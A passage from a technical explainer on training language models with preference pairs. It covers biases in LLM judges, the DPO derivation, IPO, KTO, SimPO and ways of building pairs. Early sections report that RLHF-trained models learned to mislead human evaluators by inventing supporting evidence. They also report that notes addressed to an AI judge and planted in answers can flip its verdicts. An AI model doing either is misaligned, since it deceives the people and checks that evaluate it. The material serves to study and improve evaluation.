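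Position bias is still large in some newer models. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and made them choose. The judges picked the same slot both times in 24% to 53% of the pairs, so the order decided those labels. On JudgeBench, Subramanian found that swapping the order changed 7.7% to 12.9% of verdicts for the strongest decision models and 38.6% for the smallest. The direction of the bias also differs between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on summaries, of which 794 favoured the second summary and one favoured the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142, and they were split much more evenly.

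Length and polish also affect judges' accuracy. In Subramanian's tests, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and by 12.9 to 33.1 points for the decision models when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Some judges also penalize backtracking, even when the correction is right. A trained model could exploit any of these biases or address the judge directly. Subramanian inserted a note addressed to the evaluator into the wrong response. The note reversed at most 2.3% of correct verdicts by the Claude and GPT judges, but up to 49.0% for one decision model.

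Judges sometimes prefer one trace to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. No set of quality scores can reproduce such a cycle, so it conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model, and it also undermines rankings that infer some pairs from others. Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent triples in 10.8% of samples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a 70-billion one. These figures don't have to mean that the models hold circular opinions. Suppose there is a true order and the judge gets each comparison wrong independently with probability *e*. The chance of a cycle among three traces is then

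$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

An error rate of 10% would produce cycles in 9% of triples, about as many as the experiment found. Repeating the comparisons with each pair of traces shown in both orders would show whether a particular cycle persists.

### When people approve wrong answers

Human judges have a related weakness, and training can make it worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgments. In one experiment, the reward model was trained on comparisons by users of a public chatbot site. The model trained with RLHF answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

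After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although correctness had barely improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In a programming experiment with a ten-minute limit, people's error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. To stand in for human judgment, the reward in that experiment only required a program to pass the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

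The experiments used models with seven billion parameters, strict time limits and single answers instead of pairs, so the percentages can't be applied to preference training today. But the mechanism requires only that judges reward what looks correct when they can't check it. Model judges showed the same weakness in the 2026 tests on problems with images, where they consistently preferred a wrong but well-structured trace to a short direct answer. A model trained on such labels learns to present its reasoning well, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

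### What reduces the errors

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated 55.8% of Jev's wrong verdicts on a set of health questions, compared with about 27.5% if their errors had been independent. The median verdict of the three did not beat the best single judge on any dataset. These models scored answers against criteria, but a panel that compares traces could easily have the same problem.

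Longer instructions have also had a small effect. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested models on classifying answers by accuracy. Adding long examples to the prompt raised the models' accuracy on ambiguous cases from 61.8% to 66.3% but lowered their overall accuracy from 96.6% to 96.0%. Reasoning helps more, as the JudgeBench scores show, though *MCJudgeBench* (2026) found that it doesn't always make verdicts more consistent.

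Using a stronger judge only for uncertain pairs can reduce cost without lowering accuracy. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence, averaged over both orders of the traces, was high enough, and sent the other pairs to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new pairs, 31% went to GPT-6 Astra, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of problems, the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, but 74% of the pairs went to GPT-6 Astra and the saving was only a quarter of the cost.

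A small set of trusted labels can also correct how a judge weighs different qualities. Cao and colleagues kept each model's verdicts on the separate qualities but learned new weights for them from labelled pairs. Accuracy on other pairs improved for all 21 models, rising from 66.5% to 72.0% on average. Developers can also do without a judge, for example by assuming that the larger model wrote the better trace, but then they have to find out how often that assumption is wrong.

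### Measuring the error rate by difficulty

An overall accuracy figure can hide the pairs on which a judge fails. In the test of longer instructions, 359 of the 406 errors with the basic prompt came from the ambiguous cases. Anyone with a set of problems and reference answers can check for this before labelling a large training set:

1. Sample eight attempts per problem from the model that will supply the training traces. The number of correct attempts measures the difficulty.
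2. Keep problems with at least one right and one wrong attempt, and pick one of each at random. Collect about 100 such pairs in each of three difficulty groups.
3. Show every pair to the judge in both orders, with the same instruction and the same information that it will have during labelling.
4. Count the pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, wrong in both orders, and those where the choice changes.

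The result might look like this invented example, in which the developer drops the pairs with changed choices:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Right twice | Wrong twice | Changed | Error rate of kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 92 | 3 | 5 | 3% |
| 3–5 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 9% |
| 1–2 | 54 | 21 | 25 | 28% |

Across all 300 pairs, 12% of the kept labels are wrong. But if 70% of the training pairs came from the hardest group, 20% from the middle one and 10% from the easiest, about 21% of the kept labels would be wrong. The estimate for each group is rough. With *n* kept pairs and an error rate *e*, the 95% margin is about

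$$\pm 2\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

For the hardest group, the margin of error is 10 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 38%. The estimate is still precise enough to show that the judge needs a reference answer or a stronger underlying model on those problems.

To check how the judge handles traces like A and B, people have to read some pairs with matching answers and label the steps themselves, because right-and-wrong pairs can't be used to test this. They should label the steps before they see the judge's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see a machine's assessment first tend to agree with it even when it is wrong.

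## How DPO learns from a pair of traces

Training on a preference pair changes the probabilities of thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this in two stages, first fitting a reward model to the labels and then training the language model against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single formula can replace both stages. The derivation uses only algebra and natural logarithms. Adding 1 to a trace's log-probability multiplies its probability by *e* (about 2.7).

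### The best model for a known reward

Suppose that each trace *y* for a problem *x* has a known reward *r*(*x*, *y*), which plays the part of the hidden quality score in the Bradley–Terry model. A model that maximised only this reward would write the highest-scoring trace every time, even if the high score was a mistake. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training:

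$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over traces the model writes, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: reward models are accurate only on texts like those they were trained on, and without the penalty, the model's outputs could lose their variety.

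The best possible model has a simple form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each reference probability grows by a factor that depends on the reward. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the resulting products over all traces, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here is an invented example with β = 1, in which the model can write only the four jacket traces:

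| Trace | Reference probability | Reward | Product | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 53% |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 4% |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 29% |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 14% |

The products add up to *Z* = 2.793. B and D have the same reward, so D stays four times as likely as B.

To see why no other model does better, replace $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ with $Z p^*$ in the objective. The expression in brackets becomes

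$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p^*(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the same for every model. The second term, averaged over the model's traces, is β times the KL divergence between *p* and *p*\*. That divergence can't be negative and is zero only when *p* equals *p*\*, so *p*\* is the best choice.

### The constant that cancels

The formula isn't usable yet. The rewards are unknown, and *Z* is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues avoid both problems by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

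$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

For trace A, the first term is log(0.529/0.20) = 0.97 and the second is log 2.793 = 1.03, which add up to the reward of 2. For trace C, they are −0.03 and 1.03, which add up to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. *Z* depends on the problem and not on the trace, so it is the same for both and cancels. In the example, 0.97 − (−0.03) = 1.00, which is the correct difference even though the calculation leaves out *Z*. With $y_w$ for the chosen trace ("winner") and $y_l$ for the rejected one ("loser"), the probability of the labelled order is

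$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p^*(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p^*(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid, σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ). The language model's own probabilities have taken the place of the reward model. The cancellation also removes the overall level of the rewards for each problem, so the pair gives no information about whether either trace is good.

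### The loss and its gradient

Training replaces the unknown *p*\* with the model's current probabilities *p* and adjusts them to make the labels as probable as possible. If *m* is the margin, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

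The gradient shows how the loss changes with the model's parameters, and training moves them in the opposite direction. The slope of log σ(*m*) is σ(−*m*), and the reference terms are fixed, so they drop out:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log p(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log p(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen trace and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−*m*) is the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong order, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have more influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

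Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen trace's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected trace's by 3. The margin *m* is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The modelled preference is σ(0.5) = 62%, the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.474, and the gradient weight βσ(−*m*) is 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. The table compares this with other states of the same pair.

| State | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
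|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| The example | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| Further in training | +10 | −20 | 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| Wrong direction | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.974 | 0.062 |
| Both less likely | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.038 |

Every pair starts at 50% because the model is identical to the reference model when training begins. The last row has the same loss as the example, so DPO allows the chosen trace to become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further.

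The weight never exceeds β, and it comes closest to β when the model strongly favours the trace the judge rejected. This helps when the judge is right, but it also means that a wrong label has the most influence when the model strongly favours the better trace.

### One label for thousands of tokens

The log-probability of a trace is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small changes add up. A 2,000-token trace gains 2 in log-probability if each token becomes 0.1% more likely on average. The label doesn't indicate which tokens made the trace better, and DPO gives every token the same weight.

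In the pair (A chosen, C rejected), both traces begin with "The discount leaves 40". These tokens follow the same text in both, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. After that the traces differ, and DPO pushes down everything in the rest of C, giving the correct step "the tax is 4" the same weight as the wrong total of 45. Correct steps also occur in chosen traces, so some of this unwanted pressure should average out over many pairs. Losses that compare single steps are designed to avoid this pressure.

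Length affects the margin too. Suppose the chosen trace has 1,000 tokens, the rejected one has 4,000, and training makes every token 0.1% less likely. Their log-probabilities fall by 1 and 4, so with β = 0.1 the margin rises by 0.3, although the model has learned nothing about the quality of the reasoning. If the longer trace were the chosen one, making every token more likely would have the same effect.

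Real models show a milder version of this. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured a correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token of 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after their own method, which corrects for length. The DPO-trained models did not write longer answers, however, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that DPO makes models wordier. One remedy is to divide each log-ratio by the length of its trace. Lambert reports that Liquid AI used this length-normalised form of DPO for LFM2, a 2025 model family.

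### Choosing β

A larger β increases the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the four-trace example, the optimal probability for A falls from 80% with β = 0.5 to 53% with β = 1 and 35% with β = 2.

β determines how far apart the two log-ratios must move to produce a given modelled preference. For a preference of 90%, the gap must be 4.4 with β = 0.5, 22 with β = 0.1 and 220 with β = 0.01. With a smaller β, training therefore moves the model further before the gradient fades.

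Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with little tuning. Meng and colleagues got better chat results with a smaller β in one setting, and they suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not help. A large β worked better in other settings, such as with a Llama 3 model that already followed instructions.

Values of β chosen for short chat answers may not suit long traces. A gap of 22 averages 0.11 per token across two 100-token answers but 0.0055 per token across two 2,000-token traces, so the same β allows much smaller changes to each token. Developers can test a few values and compare accuracy on problems kept out of training.

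### Pairs from the current model or from others

The derivation assumes that *p* can match *p*\* on every trace, but the loss depends only on the traces in the training pairs. If the data only compare A with C, the loss fixes the ratio between their probabilities (53 to 29 in the example) but does not constrain the probabilities of B and D. A model that wrote A 5.3% of the time, C 2.9% and D 91.8% would have the same loss as the best model. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result.

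Their theory also explains when the probability of a trace should rise. DPO compares how often a trace wins in the data with how often the current model predicts it will win. If a trace wins 70% of its comparisons but the model predicts 80%, the next step lowers its probability, even though it usually wins. A trace that never appears in the data gets no direct signal.

This analysis assumes that training can adjust each response separately, which isn't true of a language model. When Kim and colleagues trained on one pair, a response similar to the chosen one also became more likely. Training can therefore affect traces outside the data, but the loss doesn't ensure that the effect is good.

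Sampling both traces from the current model gives pairs that include the mistakes it actually makes. Lowering the probability of an error it would almost never make does little good. The samples become outdated as the model changes, so Kim and colleagues recommend training in rounds, with new pairs and an updated reference model each time.

Reusing pairs from other models takes less work than making new ones, and those pairs can contain approaches that the current model would rarely find. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the model to imitate the chosen responses in such pairs, then using the result as the reference model. Lambert recommends including at least some responses from the model being trained.

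Meng and colleagues got much better results with fresh pairs than with an existing dataset. They sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. But the fresh pairs came from models that already followed instructions, while they trained weaker models on the existing pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

### How much the choice of loss matters

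Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) analysed 33 methods and grouped nine others with DPO because they lead to the same preference order. Methods in the same group can still train differently. Lambert thinks the loss matters far less than the starting model and the data.

Three alternatives are identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to its own, after a correction for length:

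| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 11.8% | 13.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 14.4% | 14.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 35.6% | 33.1% | 44.7% |

SimPO came first and DPO second for all four models, but Meng and colleagues, who ran the comparison on chat questions, invented SimPO. KTO scored well above DPO on grade-school mathematics, also in a test run by its inventors. Neither comparison used preference pairs of reasoning traces, so the main practical reason to choose each method is the problem it solves.

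### A separate reward model and reinforcement learning

The two-stage method fits a reward model, with parameters φ, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\varphi(x,y_w) - r_\varphi(x,y_l)\big)$$

It then puts this reward into the objective with the KL penalty and trains the language model on its own samples. In theory, the optimum is the same as DPO's if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences and the reward model learns them perfectly. In practice, the methods differ because a reward model can score new traces that no judge has read, so the language model can keep learning from its latest mistakes.

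Reinforcement learning takes more work than DPO, since developers must train an additional model and generate text throughout training. In the original DPO experiments, the extra work brought no benefit. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. But the models had at most six billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved mathematics.

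Lambert considers DPO a simpler and more stable way to train a solid model, but he thinks its best results are slightly worse because a fixed dataset covers only some of the traces a model might write. A reward model makes sense for teams that have the resources for large-scale sampling and a grader that stays reliable on new traces. Reinforcement learning can also take rewards directly from an answer check, and some versions score each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem.

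### IPO for near-certain preferences

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) found a weakness in DPO's penalty. If A is ranked above C in every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the difference between their rewards is infinite. The best DPO model then gives C a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

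Such certainty can easily arise by chance. If 80% of judges would prefer A, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and a single judge's label is always unanimous. When pairs are built from an answer check, the preference is always certain because a correct answer always beats a wrong one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model unintentionally reduces the problem because it never fits the infinite difference in reward. Stopping training early also helps.

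IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here τ controls the penalty, as β does in DPO. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5, the same as the gap in the numerical example (2 + 3). IPO would leave that gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it. If the gap grew to 8, IPO would reduce it. If judges instead split 80 to 20 on a pair, the best gap would be 3 under IPO with τ = 0.1 and 13.9 under DPO with β = 0.1.

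IPO maximises a trace's chance of beating a rival drawn from the data, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. This chance can't exceed 100%. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that IPO allows circular preferences. How good a trace looks therefore depends on its rivals. If trace C usually beats D but loses to A, it looks good among copies of D and bad among copies of A.

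With long traces, the fixed target can leave the rejected trace more likely than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO adds the same margin to whatever gap the reference model had. If the rejected trace starts 40 units ahead in log-probability, a target of 5 leaves it 35 ahead. DPO often leaves the rejected response ahead too. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability per token in about half of the training pairs.

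IPO is worth trying when each pair has a single label and DPO is overfitting, for instance during many passes over a small dataset. Its results in the chat comparison give little reason to make it the default.

Conservative DPO, which Lambert also describes, is another option when the judge's error rate is known. It assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m)$$

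With the 28% error rate from the invented table of hard problems, the best margin is 0.94, which corresponds to a preference of 72%. The loss therefore does not push the model to become more certain than the labels justify.

### SimPO for length and the missing reference model

SimPO scores a trace by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen trace to lead by a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log p(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

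|*y*| is the number of tokens in the trace. Suppose the chosen trace averages −0.3 per token and the rejected one −0.5. With β = 2, their scores are −0.6 and −1.0, regardless of length. The lead of 0.4 is below a margin of γ = 0.5, so the modelled preference is only 48% and the pair still has a strong influence. Each token in a 4,000-token trace gets a quarter of the push it would get in a 1,000-token trace.

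Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. These values of β aren't comparable with DPO's, because SimPO averages the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of summing them and has no reference model. Without the averaging, which corrects for length, the score for the Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero reduced the score to 16.8%.

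The memory saving is a weaker argument for SimPO than it may seem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues measured only about 10% less peak memory per processor and 20% less running time for SimPO than for an ordinary DPO program. DPO users can also calculate the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and remove the model from memory.

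SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss limits how far the model can drift. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with careful tuning and a small learning rate, but they acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text gets worse. SimPO suits pairs whose lengths differ a lot, provided developers check the model's output during training. Length-normalised DPO is more cautious because it corrects for length and keeps the reference model. *MDPO* (2025) builds on SimPO for mathematical reasoning.

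### KTO for unpaired labels

KTO learns from single traces labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. If *R* is the change in a trace's log-probability from the reference model, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(R - z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - R))\big]$$

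The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted overall. KTO calculates it by pairing problems with responses to other problems in the same batch. If the model made good traces more likely only by making everything more likely, $z_0$ would rise too and cancel the gain. With β = 0.1, both λ set to 1 and $z_0$ = 0, the chosen trace from the numerical example (*R* = 2) has a loss of 0.45 and the rejected one (*R* = −3) has a loss of 0.43.

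The two λ values compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad traces. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $\lambda_U$ = 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 when there are ten bad traces for every good one. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the good examples, and their method still did better than DPO trained on the full dataset.

The most relevant result is on GSM8K, where a model scored 39.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% when the training data kept only one response per prompt, which removed all pairs. The training data were general chat preferences, and DPO hardly changed the starting score, so the gap may be smaller with pairs made for mathematics. KTO was also sensitive to its settings. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced its score to 45.0%.

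KTO handles wrong labels differently from DPO. Its gradient fades when a trace is far from the reference point in either direction, so a trace labelled good has little effect on training if the model has made it much less likely. This protects against mislabelled examples, but it can also keep the model from learning from difficult correct ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data if the model learns too little.

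KTO works well with pass-or-fail labels from an answer check, especially when most attempts at a problem have the same result. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, DPO can use them only after a judge has ranked them. KTO can use all eight as bad examples without a ranking, although they give the model no example of a correct solution.

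## Which whole traces to pair

A model trained with DPO can learn only from the differences between the chosen and rejected traces, so the rule for building pairs largely determines what it learns. Some rules require developers to have a reference answer or a worked solution for every problem, while one requires only two models of different sizes.

### Correct answers over incorrect ones

Pang and colleagues paired correct attempts with incorrect ones in repeated rounds, using the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K:

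1. Sample 30 attempts per problem from the current model and split them into correct and incorrect by their final answers.
2. Pair the first attempt on each list, then the second, and so on until the problem has ten pairs. If a list runs out, start it again. Drop problems that have no incorrect attempts.
3. Train on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, with the current model as the reference model.
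4. Repeat with new attempts from the newly trained model.

The starting model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2023, solved 55.6% of the test problems. It reached 73.1% after one round, then 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Fresh attempts helped more than extra pairs, since doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%. In the last two rounds, Pang and colleagues made the sampling more random, hoping to get enough incorrect attempts from a model that now made fewer mistakes.

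Imitation did worse, reaching 63.5% with SFT on the worked solutions and 65.2% with SFT on the model's own correct attempts. Training on the correct attempts also made the incorrect ones more likely, which the rejected trace in a pair is meant to prevent. But the better scores from training on pairs weren't due to the pairing rule alone. Pang and colleagues also added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen trace. Without it, one round of DPO on the same pairs reached only 61.8%, below both SFT results.

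### A good trace over a damaged one

Developers who already have step-by-step solutions can make the rejected traces from them. Lahlou and colleagues replaced every digit in a correct step with a random one, so that "the discount leaves 40" might become "the discount leaves 73". They skipped steps without digits. Their pairs contrast single steps that follow the same correct beginning, but the method would also work on whole solutions.

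Falcon2-11B, the model they trained, solved 55.4% of GSM8K after SFT and 58.9% after DPO with corrupted digits. Using three corrupted versions of each step raised this to 59.3%. On AQuA, a harder set of algebra questions, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 35.0%. These gains are surprising because random digits don't look much like real mistakes. Lahlou and colleagues also tried rejected steps written by small models, which should contain more natural errors. These gave 53.7% with Gemma 2B and 56.1% with Llama 7B, even after the researchers corrupted the digits to make sure the steps were wrong.

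Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the order of the two small models is uncertain. The benefit of corrupted digits is more credible because it appeared again with a different model, Mistral 7B, and with AQuA as the training set. The benefit may be narrow, however, since accuracy on science questions was 76.0%, almost the same as before any training.

Paired traces can also differ in their reasoning but have the same final response. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) prefer a model's original trace to a later reconstruction that leads to the same response.

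### A stronger model over a weaker one

The simplest rule uses neither answers nor a judge. For every problem, it takes the chosen response from the larger of two models and the rejected response from the smaller one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that the quality gap (the "delta") between two such responses can improve the model being trained, even if neither response is better than what that model already writes. The hypothesis covers cases where imitating the chosen response would not improve the model and might make it worse.

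Their main test started from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training Llama models. Its developers collected responses to 271,000 prompts, many from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. They paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. This removed the scoring cost and cut the computation for generating responses to about 6% of the original.

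One of the pairs comes from a problem in which Dani brings 30 cupcakes for a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide, and three students are absent. The 3B model counts 26 people and answers that 4 cupcakes are left. The 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and answers 6. In other pairs, the larger model only gives more detail or explains an answer that the smaller model states without reasons.

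| Preference data for the 8B model | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the expensive one. Its 0.4-point lead means little because it comes from the best of five random seeds and has no error bars. Tülu 3's developers had also picked their best run.

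Qwen 3B's average score understates the strength of its responses on math. It averages 57.5, close to the 8B model's 57.2, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 and the 8B model scores 31.2. The chosen solutions to such problems therefore came from a model that was far better at them. GSM8K gives cleaner evidence that a model can learn from weaker responses. Qwen 1.5B solves only 66.2% of those problems, but training the 8B model to prefer Qwen 1.5B's responses to the 0.5B model's raised the 8B model's score from 76.0% to 79.8%.

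Model size was also a fairly good label. It matched GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of the 3B and 1.5B pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9. The recipe also worked on a second starting model, OLMo 2 7B, where it scored 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original preference data.

But the larger model isn't better at everything. Qwen 3B is easier than Qwen 1.5B to trick into answering harmful requests, and the 8B model's score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on pairs of their outputs. The score also fell to 79.1 with the Tülu 3 data, so the prompts are probably part of the cause. Still, anyone who uses model size as the label should check which of the two models is better at each thing they care about.

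### How two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues proved that this can happen in logistic regression, a much simpler model that answers yes-or-no questions. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, and the correct answer depends on which side of a flat boundary the input falls. A direction θ\* describes the correct boundary, and each model has its own direction. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and θ\*. A model that is 36° off is right 80% of the time, one that is 54° off is right 70% of the time, and one that is 72° off is right 60% of the time.

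Suppose that the 80% model is the student, and that the 70% and 60% models are teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. When the teachers agree on an input, the upward and downward pushes cancel. When they disagree, the student moves towards the stronger teacher's label. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction of the stronger teacher minus the weaker one. If both directions have length 1, each consists of a useful part along θ\* and an error *e* at right angles to it:

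$$\theta_c - \theta_r = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

Here α is the cosine of the angle between a teacher and θ\*. It is 0.588 for the stronger teacher and 0.309 for the weaker, so the useful part of the difference is 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279. This part is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the stronger one, even if both are weak.

Training can still fail if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own error $e_0$. The first steps improve the student if

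$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

where the angle brackets measure how far the errors point the same way. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so this overlap is usually tiny. With the accuracies in the example and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve the student. The formula also suggests a reason for taking both teachers from the same model family: any errors they share cancel in $e_c - e_r$.

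The proof is more informative about the direction of the change than about its size. If the three models' errors don't overlap at all, the student can reach at most 80.2% accuracy by moving in this direction, and moving slightly more than twice as far undoes the gain. The language models improved by several points, so something else must have contributed. The pairs may have brought out abilities that the 8B model already had but seldom used.

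### How good the chosen trace has to be

Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to separate the size of the gap from the quality of the chosen response. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The 8B model's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, but levelled off beyond that. Results with the Tülu 3 data followed the same pattern, although its chosen responses averaged 4.44 and those from Qwen 3B only 3.98.

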